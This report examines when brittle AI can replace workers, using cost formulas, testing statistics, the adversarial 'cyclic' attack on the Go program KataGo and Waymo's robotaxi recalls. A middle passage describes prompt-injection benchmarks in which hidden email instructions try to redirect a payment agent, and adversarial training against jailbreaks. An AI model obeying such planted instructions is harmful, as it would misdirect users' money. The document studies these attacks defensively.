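# Automating jobs with AI that is not robust: which occupations are at risk and what failures cost

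## What robustness is and how to price a failure

Robustness is how well an artificial intelligence (AI) system keeps performing when its inputs are unusual, changed or chosen by an opponent. It matters for employment because a system can do a job well on ordinary days and still fail badly on unusual ones. An employer can't decide whether to let a system work unsupervised just from knowing that it costs less than a worker and gets nearly every case right. The decision also depends on how much more often the system fails than the worker would, how many of those failures go undetected, and what each one costs.

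Discussions of jobs "at risk" from AI mix two risks, that the worker will lose the job and that people who depend on the work will be harmed. Often one risk is high when the other is low. A refund clerk may well lose the job to software whose mistakes cost customers a few dollars each. Where one mistake can kill, that danger may protect the worker's job, but an employer who underestimates the failure rate may automate it anyway, leaving the worker without a job and the public in danger.

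### The vocabulary

Average-case performance is how well a system does on typical inputs, and worst-case performance is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. A navigation app can have excellent average-case performance, saving a delivery driver ten minutes on most trips, and still send a tall van under a low bridge once a year, where it gets stuck. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 talk about a superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat, Wang, Gleave and colleagues argued that being superhuman most of the time is not enough for self-driving cars or automated traders if they can still fail catastrophically.

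A system is brittle if it performs well in ordinary conditions and fails abruptly outside them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-booking AI agent, which is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps rather than only answering. The agent books the right flight for "Friday morning" but the wrong one for "Friday AM". Reliability is a broader notion that covers consistent results across runs, robustness to change, failures that users can predict, and limits on the harm those failures do. A refund agent that approves the same request on three attempts and denies it on two is unreliable, whatever its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues measured agents on all four properties and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

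Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which people use it. For example, a bakery that relies on a sales forecast built on ordinary weeks will order far too little flour when a festival comes to town. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models a firm that must choose which cases to automate while the system's reliability drifts. It assumes, without measuring, that drift adds most to the expected cost of the cases that were already riskiest. That assumption seems sensible for planning.

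An adversarial attack is an input or strategy chosen to make a system fail, such as wording shared on a shopping forum that gets a chatbot to approve any claim. A correlated failure is the same fault appearing in every copy of a system at once. Human cashiers usually misread different banknotes at different times, but one bad software update can make every till in a chain reject the same note on the same morning.

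A system automates a task when its output takes effect without a person's approval, as when software sends replies to complaints. It augments a worker when a person checks or uses the output first, as when the software drafts replies for a clerk. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest, which may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable working on its own. The employer's costs come from undetected failures, which are errors that nobody catches before they do damage.

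### The break-even rule

Automating a task pays only if

*saving per task > extra rate of undetected failures × loss per failure.*

Workers make mistakes too, so the rate that matters is the *extra* rate, meaning how much more often the system fails than a worker does. Suppose a clerk lets an error through in 1% of cases, the system does so in 1.5%, and the system saves $4 a case. The extra rate is 0.5%, so the system breaks even when each failure costs $4 ÷ 0.005 = $800. It is worth using at a refund desk, where a typical mistake might cost $60 and the extra failures would therefore cost about 30 cents a case. If each error costs $100,000 and the saving is still $4, the extra rate must stay below $4 ÷ $100,000, or 0.004%, which is one case in 25,000. The same system's extra rate is 125 times that limit.

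If the system fails less often than the worker, the extra failure rate is negative and automation pays however much a failure costs, provided that the system's failures cost no more on average than the worker's. That condition may not hold, because software can fail in different ways from people.

The loss per failure is also an average, so a rare, expensive failure can raise it sharply. Suppose 999 of every thousand refund errors cost $60 each and the remaining one exposes a customer database at a cost of $2 million. The average loss is then about $2,060, which exceeds the $800 limit, but an employer who checked several hundred errors would probably have seen none above $60. Rabanser and colleagues likewise treat risk as the probability of a violation times its expected severity. They keep this figure out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would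 hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%.

### What checking buys

An employer can pay someone to check the AI's output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. In the model, more checking catches more errors, but each extra unit of effort catches fewer than the last and costs at least as much, possibly much more. A checker can spot glaring mistakes at a glance, but finding the rest takes recalculation or a call to an expert. The worker then redoes whatever the check catches. The saving from using AI therefore has to cover the checking, the redoing, and the losses from errors the check misses.

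Suppose a system saves $4 a case and errs in 0.5% of cases where the worker would make no errors. Each undetected failure costs $2,000, a check costs $1.50, and redoing a case costs $20.

| Cost per case | No check | Check catches 60% | Check catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | $0 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Redoing caught errors | $0 | $0.06 | $0.09 |
| Loss from missed errors | $10.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
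| Total, against a saving of $4 | $10.00 | $5.56 | $2.59 |

Automation loses money here unless a check catches at least about 76% of errors. If the loss were $100,000, the check would have to catch about 99.5%. Adding a human reviewer is therefore not enough unless the reviewer catches errors at the required rate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which automation lowers operating cost but raises the chance that a failure turns into harm. According to the paper, a firm must estimate that chance from data in its own setting before it can use the formula.

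### Errors over many steps

Much of the work that employers want to automate is a chain of steps. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p* and nobody repairs errors, a task of *t* steps succeeds with probability *pᵗ*. A fifty-step task succeeds about 61% of the time when each step is 99% reliable, and about 95% of the time when each is 99.9% reliable. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this relationship to calculate the number of steps at which success falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*, or 69 steps at 99%. Small gains in reliability per step therefore make much longer tasks possible. But a fifty-step refund case stays within a 0.5% failure rate only if each step fails no more than about once in 10,000 attempts.

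Both assumptions are doubtful. Sinha and colleagues asked models to keep a simple running sum, planted errors in the record of earlier turns, and found that the models then made more errors of their own, so plain multiplication gives too high a success rate. Models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected. Plain multiplication can also give too low a rate, because an agent that notices an error can fix it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The typical error entered about a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The sample includes only failed runs, so it cannot show how often agents catch an error and go on to succeed.

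Researchers disagree about how the risk of failure changes over a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of the time a human would need, so that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. He has since withdrawn this and, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the rate falls as the task proceeds. Zhao replies in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that the data behind that analysis cannot show that the rate falls. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the curve of success against length can look like a falling rate even when the rate within every task is constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative, and Zhao tentatively interprets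 them as showing a rising rate for some models, under assumptions that the data cannot verify.

This matters to employers because the usual headline figure is the length of task that an agent completes half the time. If that length is eight hours and the failure rate is constant, the agent would complete tasks of about seven minutes with 99% reliability. Under the falling failure rate that Hamilton estimated, the figure is nearer 25 seconds. Ord notes that another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives an answer about twenty times longer. He calls the 99% figures "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

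### Why testing struggles with rare failures

The natural response is to test the system until its failure rate is clear. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. A tester therefore needs about 3*N* trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than 1 in *N*. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact count for a 1% rate as 299. Medicine has long used this "rule of three" to estimate how common a side effect could be when none appeared in a drug trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

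Suppose again that the worker makes practically no errors. The refund desk, which can tolerate one failure in 200, needs about 600 trials without a failure, perhaps a few days' work. The job where an error costs $100,000 needs 75,000. If one of those trials fails, the requirement grows to roughly 119,000.

Even a run of that length without failures is weaker evidence than it seems. A failure counts only if somebody recognises it, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly a study looked for harm before believing a report of none. The failures that matter most here are those that ordinary checking misses, so the test needs more reliable checking than the job will have. The trials must also resemble real use, and they do so less under distribution shift, when real inputs come to differ from the tested ones. Random trials are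 nearly worthless for predicting failures under deliberate attack, because a phrase that breaks the system may never come up in a million ordinary conversations, while an attacker who knows it will type it every time.

A system can also fail in ways that nobody has thought of. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, compare a tester to a naturalist estimating the chance that the next animal will belong to a species not yet seen. They construct an upper limit on the chance that the next session brings a new kind of failure, and the limit stays valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. The plain 3*N* rule does not stay valid under those conditions. If a team restarts the count after every failure and stops at the first clean run that is long enough, almost any system will eventually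 pass.

### What sets the price of a failure

The loss in the break-even rule depends on six features of the work: severity, reversibility, time to detection, the number of copies, the presence of an opponent, and who bears the loss.

Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents, each right 80% of the time. One misnames folders, which takes seconds to correct, and the other permanently deletes shared documents. An employer would pay less for the second agent because its failures are more severe and harder to reverse. Backups are often not enough once an agent acts on the outside world. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs, and they point out that a restored agent may repeat a payment that has already gone out.

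Time to detection multiplies the other costs of a failure. At 1,000 cases a day, a fault that affects 0.5% of them produces five bad decisions if someone finds it the same evening and 1,250 if finding it takes 250 working days. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) counts this delay as part of the cost of verification, even if the check itself takes minutes, because someone is liable for as long as the error stays hidden.

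The number of copies affects how losses are spread over time more than it affects the average loss. With the same 1,000 cases a day, a saving of $4 per case and a loss of $800 per failure, scattered failures at a rate of 0.5% cost $4,000 a day, which the saving just covers. If the failures instead come from a fault that hits every copy on one day in 200, the average loss is the same, but the loss on that day is $800,000. The break-even rule gives the same result in both cases, even though a firm with $500,000 in the bank could not cover the $800,000 loss from its cash. An opponent makes matters worse because the failure rate is no longer fixed. Anyone who finds a profitable flaw will use it until someone fixes it, and the failure rate among honest customers does not predict how much the firm will lose.

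An employer who can leave the damage from failures with customers will put a small number into the rule and automate work even when the combined losses to everyone exceed the savings. Workers' incentives can differ from their institution's in the same way. In one illustration by Huang and colleagues, the AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. A success is worth 8 to the worker and 14 to the institution, while a failure loses them 6 and 12 respectively. Suppose the task takes 2 units of the worker's effort, and the worker is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worthwhile. The worker gets 2.5 from doing the task by hand and 3.1 from passing it to the AI unchecked, so the worker uses the AI, and the institution's return falls from 6.9 to 4.9.

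## A superhuman Go program that amateurs can beat

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is one of the best-studied brittle systems, and its failures do no damage. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Computers overtook the best human players in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo, which the computer scientist David Wu released in 2019, is even stronger, and anyone can download it.

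KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a position, suggests promising moves and estimates the chance of winning. The search then plays out what might follow from those moves. Each simulated position counts as a "visit", and more visits make the program stronger. The network learned by self-play, playing many games against copies of itself and adjusting towards whatever won. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move it is already much stronger than any human.

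### How the attack works

Wang and colleagues looked for weaknesses in KataGo by training a second program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of it. The adversary began with random play and faced early, weak versions of KataGo first, advancing to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It had no access to the network's internals and could make only legal moves.

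The adversary first exploited the way a game of Go ends, which is when both players pass. It secured one corner, left a few doomed stones in KataGo's territory and passed. KataGo passed too, and lost, because under the computer scoring rules these stones stopped most of its territory from counting. Two humans would have agreed that KataGo had won. Some Go players therefore doubted that this was a real exploit, as Gleave, McLean and colleagues acknowledge in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023). The researchers patched KataGo so that it would not pass too early, and repeated the attack.

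The second weakness is the important one. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of its own stones, then slowly builds a wall around the ring. With enemy stones on both sides, the ring gradually loses the empty points next to it. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group, which has almost no empty points left and cannot escape. An amateur would do this without much thought. KataGo doesn't, because its network rates such rings as almost indestructible. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often one move before it loses the ring and the game.

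This "cyclic" attack won 96% of games (1,007 of 1,052) against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits a move. Raising KataGo's search to 10 million visits cut the adversary's win rate only to 72%. That rate comes from 50 games, so the true one could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 84%, but even 58% is far too high. Ten million visits take over an hour a move on a good home computer. For comparison, Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo can reportedly consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. The adversary used 600 visits a move, and its training took 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

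The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it easily. It beats KataGo only by steering the game into the one kind of position that KataGo misjudges. Other programs misjudge it too. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which are both superhuman. According to Gleave and colleagues, the best human players would struggle to win 1%.

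People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and an amateur player, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server more than 90% of the time, without a computer's help. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a professional to beat practically anyone. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one when he was given two extra stones. He had said beforehand that winning an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. He had spent months studying the program, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as unsure he could repeat the result consistently. The comparison is loose because the two men faced different versions of KataGo, but knowing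 one flaw helped an amateur far more against the program than Shin's skill helped him.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

Go should be an easy place to fix such a flaw, for reasons listed in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025). The program's ordinary play is far above human level, an attacker can only make legal moves, and defenders had a specific attack to defend against, which people find easy to understand and block. Because Go is a contest, learning to resist an opponent is part of learning to play well, and self-play supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. Mathematicians have also proved that in idealised versions of self-play, the players approach a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

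Tseng and colleagues tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, starts a small share of self-play games from positions taken from the attack. For the second, the researchers ran nine rounds of training, each time training KataGo against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against the improved KataGo. For the third, they trained a new program from scratch, using a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might miss a large ring, whereas a vision transformer relates all parts of the board directly.

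| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions in training (December 2023 version) | "Gift" attack, without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training (December 2023 version) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring attack from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
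| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did work against the attacks they were built for. After training on attack positions, KataGo no longer lost to the original adversary. Retraining that adversary raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% as much computation as the defence, and its strategy hardly changed. *Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) describes a new attack, the "gift" attack, in which KataGo gives up two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This revives a group that the adversary had lost.

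The nine-round defence gave partial protection. The separately trained attack in the table won 81% of games at 512 visits, where the program plays well above human strength, but only 4% at 4,096. The vision transformer is harder to judge because it was a weaker player. The researchers' project site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. At 512 visits, the vision transformer lost 2.5% of games even to the original adversary, which had never played against one.

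A later design that mixes the two types of network does better. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) report that it cut the original adversary's success rate from 70% to 24%. They started 720 games from positions where the ring was already on the board, so the defender had to escape. However, they did not test the new network against a fresh adversary trained to beat it, and the earlier defences failed that test.

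Nobody has established why the flaw persists. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since a copy of KataGo has the same blind spot as the original. If neither copy attacks rings correctly, neither will learn that rings are vulnerable, even over millions of games. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the convolutional network that lost 70% of games in the experiment by Ju and colleagues had learned from a million games between strong humans, with no self-play. Large rings are rare in human games as well, so the common cause may be a shortage of examples. But KataGo has since trained on many examples and still fails on variations that look trivial to a person. A reader of the Alignment Forum copy of *Beyond the Board* suggested that the newer attacks work because the collapse comes too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

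More encouragingly for defenders, finding the attacks in the nine-round experiment took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. An operator who learns of an attack can therefore fix that particular weakness with fairly little computing, though the attack will already have harmed its first victims.

### What a failure costs in a game and at work

KataGo's users lose nothing when the ring strategy beats it, because only a game is at stake. A similar failure in a program that fills prescriptions in a pharmacy could harm patients.

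Both players in a Go game accept the score, although the argument over the passing trick was about which scoring rules should count. A pharmacy has several aims that conflict, such as serving people quickly, catching dangerous drug combinations and not sending patients away without medicine they need. There is no final score to measure whether the software struck the right balance, and it may learn to do well on whichever aim its developers found easiest to measure.

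A Go program can also play many practice games, and losing them harms no one. KataGo's network had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single high-end graphics processor. A pharmacy program can practise on past records or simulated patients, but it can't give real patients the wrong drug to see what happens, and a rare combination of illnesses may come up only once in several years.

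Go players can start again after a loss, but a patient who has taken the wrong drug can't. A loss in Go is also bounded, however large the margin. *Adversarial policies in Go* includes six sample games in which the adversary beat KataGo by between 106 and 138 points, and each counts as one loss, the same as a defeat by half a point. A dosing error ten times as large can cause a death instead of a headache. The patient, unlike a Go player, also had no part in deciding to rely on the software.

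In the break-even rule, unclear aims and scarce practice probably raise the failure rate. Permanent harm, unbounded losses and injured bystanders raise the cost of each failure but not the rate. KataGo is good evidence that a failure rate can be hidden, but it doesn't show what a failure costs at work.

Unlike Go, however, most jobs have no determined opponent. Hardly anybody gains when a pharmacy makes a mistake, and in ordinary games KataGo almost never meets the position that defeats it. The number of attackers then matters more than how often an attack succeeds. At the refund desk from the previous section, the system saves $4 a case and each failure costs $800. Suppose that the system matches the clerk on honest claims, and that a trick like the ring attack fools it 96% of the time but never fools the clerk. Automation still saves money as long as fewer than about one customer in 190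 uses the trick. That proportion could rise, because an amateur can learn the ring attack from a video, even though finding it took a research team and a great deal of computing.

Attacks that rarely succeed can also be worth more at work than in a game. A 6.1% success rate against Leela Zero matters little in Go, but someone who could submit false claims with the same success rate, at no cost and with no limit on attempts, would have an even chance of at least one payout by the eleventh try. The obvious remedy is to limit attempts, which most businesses can do.

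Unlike a Go program, which has to move, a worker can also stop and ask, but this helps only if something prompts the worker to do so. An instruction to consult a person when unsure would have done little for KataGo, whose estimated chance of winning was above 99% until shortly before the collapse. A person watching could have stepped in, and even an amateur would have known what to do. But that person would have had to pay attention throughout the game and overrule a program that is right in nearly every other disagreement with an amateur.

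### How far Go can carry the argument

Wang and colleagues conclude from these results that gains in capability do not always bring adequate robustness, and they base their warning about driverless cars and automated trading on this. Gleave and colleagues go further and call it unwise, for now, to deploy AI in any security-critical setting. Tseng and colleagues argue that if robustness cannot be achieved in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended work.

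One clear counterexample is enough to show that a system can outperform every human on average and still make ridiculous mistakes. Wu accepts this about his program. He told Scientific American, in *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". A long record of use is not much reassurance either. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before they did.

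The argument that AI must be harder to make robust in other settings is weaker. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. The programs that the cyclic attack is known to beat all have similar designs, and most learned through self-play. Researchers haven't yet tested whether Go programs would be more robust if trained with the methods behind the best poker and Stratego programs, which aim more directly at strategies that an opponent can't exploit. The language models that now do office work learn mainly from human text, so even if self-play explains the vulnerability in Go, that explanation doesn't directly apply to them.

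Recent work on language models supports part of the analogy. *AutoDojo* (2026) tests AI agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. The benchmark keeps rewording the instructions until they get past the agent's defence. As in Go, the attacker can adapt to the defence, and filters that try to detect malicious text do badly. The most robust agents had limits on where the details of an action could come from. For example, a payment agent might accept an account number only from its user, so an email containing a different number could not redirect the money. A Go program has no comparable protection because it can't refuse its opponent's legal moves, so in this respect it is harder to defend than an agent doing much office work.

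Training attackers and defenders together has also worked better with language models than it did with KataGo. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) measures how often attackers can get a model to give harmful answers it should refuse. After joint training, the success rate fell from 45% to 7% for one standard attack method, from 49% to 10% for another, and from 62% to 25% for a third. These methods adapt their prompts to the model, but they don't train a new adversary at length, which is how researchers broke the Go defences. Even the reduced success rates are too high for an agent that can move money without approval.

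The Go results apply most directly to work where someone profits from the system's mistakes and can easily practise on a copy of it, and where nothing limits what the system will do unsupervised. Trading is close to this. Driving mostly isn't, because other road users want to avoid a crash as much as the passenger does. For work like driving, the Go results show that a serious blind spot can survive years of heavy use, but only records from the road can show how often a vehicle encounters one.

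## Taxi drivers: fewer crashes, and failures a learner would avoid

Waymo runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and other American cities. On city streets, its cars injure people far less often than human drivers do. But the cars have also driven past stopped school buses, into floodwater and between the cones that close off road works, which a learner knows not to do. Few of these failures appear in Waymo's safety figures, which count only crashes on surface streets. Most caused no crash, and many happened on freeways.

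### How Waymo measures its safety

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. On its public data page, Waymo estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are derived from Waymo's published figures.

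| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo builds its benchmark for human drivers from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its taxis use and leaves out freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, since dense districts have more crashes. For injuries of any severity, it also adds crashes not reported to police, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, estimates are 32% of all injury crashes. Waymo's own crash counts come from reports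 that NHTSA requires and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The figure for serious crashes is based on only three events, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also marks a crash's severity as unknown if it can't get the police report in time. If three of these unknown crashes were serious, the reduction would still be 90%.

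The benchmark covers every motorist in the area, including drunk and distracted ones, whereas a robotaxi replaces a taxi driver, who is presumably sober and gets a lot of practice. Waymo says that no public data exist for taxi or ride-hailing drivers. To match Waymo, those drivers would need to have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average motorist, which seems unlikely, but the gap between Waymo and the workers it replaces is probably smaller than the table suggests. Newer cars explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human drivers of recent models. Robotaxis could also have fewer injury crashes because they have no driver to injure, but Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the reduction in airbag crashes was as large as the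 reduction in injury crashes.

Journals have peer-reviewed Waymo's method and its results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The current figures use the same method on more data, and Waymo publishes enough of that data for outsiders to repeat the calculations. In a statement published by Waymo (2026) with an earlier edition of the figures, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan's transport research institute said that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. The claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on surface streets is well supported.

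### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says its mileage is still too small to give a statistically reliable figure for deaths, so it does not publish a separate one. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so the rule of three from the first section means Waymo would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that its cars do better. A fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would average 2.7 fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and would have about a 7% chance of having none.

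Of Waymo's three crashes with serious injury or death, anywhere from none to all three could have been fatal. If one was, the mileage needed rises to about 475 million. If all three were, the fleet's fatal crash rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, no better than the human figure. That figure is only a rough guide because it covers all roads and is based on the number of crashes, while Waymo counts the vehicles involved.

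More miles won't settle the matter completely, because the total combines miles driven by many versions of the software. A new release can introduce a fault that could not have shown up in the earlier miles, as one did in August 2025.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how, in Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside such a bus, then drove around the front, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation after a media report, and considered other such incidents likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

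*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the regulator, NHTSA, explains the cause. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It corrected the software on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed the recall, a legal notice of a safety defect that didn't require taking the cars to a garage.

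Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the company said it had updated the software. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this situation. The district counted 19 violations in all and asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times.

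*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by federal crash investigators at the NTSB, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 that had a different cause. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It then asked a remote assistance agent, a person who advises the cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The software had stopped and checked, as a careful learner would, but the agent, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo did. Nobody was hurt.

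In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, the agency noted that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, but schools were closed for the summer during part of that time, and violations that nobody notices don't lead to citations.

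### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with no human supervisor inside struck a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and Waymo reported minor injuries. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), it happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The regulator is examining whether the car's driving, including its speed, was cautious enough for that setting.

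This case is harder to call a failure than the school bus incidents, because a careful human driver might have hit the child too. But such a driver might instead have slowed to walking pace on seeing the double-parked cars and the crossing guard, before any child appeared. We cannot use crash statistics to decide which comparison is right for a single event.

### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, and the car slowed down but still drove in. That same day Waymo barred its cars from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent remedy. Its recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles.

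Despite the restrictions, flash floods in Atlanta caught several cars in May, and one had to be recovered, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Waymo paused its service there. Restrictions based on weather and maps only help where someone has foreseen the flood, which is hard to do with flash floods.

### Road works, hand signals and closed lanes

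Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, and by the following spring its cars were entering closed freeway lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo listed one case on 11 April and five on 19 April, all in Phoenix, of cars driving past ramp closure signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard.

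This could be terrifying for passengers. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée in May, told CBS News that their car sped up in a construction zone with police in the distance (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). He thought they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles in June and began updating them on the 16th. It resumed some freeway operations nine days later and began offering passengers freeway routes again on 29 July, first in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026).

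Another fault involved police officers directing traffic by hand. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo car stopped at an intersection when an officer signalled it to. When passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the car moved forward and hit another vehicle, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A person would assume the officer's instruction still held. The fix reached the last cars on 6 November, six months after the crash.

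By then the freeway problem had returned. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. KPBS's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety", because people and equipment are present in construction zones. The department said the incidents had recurred despite an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrections after May.

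Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere. On 19 November it filed two recalls, one for the closed lanes and one for the hand signals, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo had told the regulator the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, and that the company was still working on a remedy.

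### Why the failures recur

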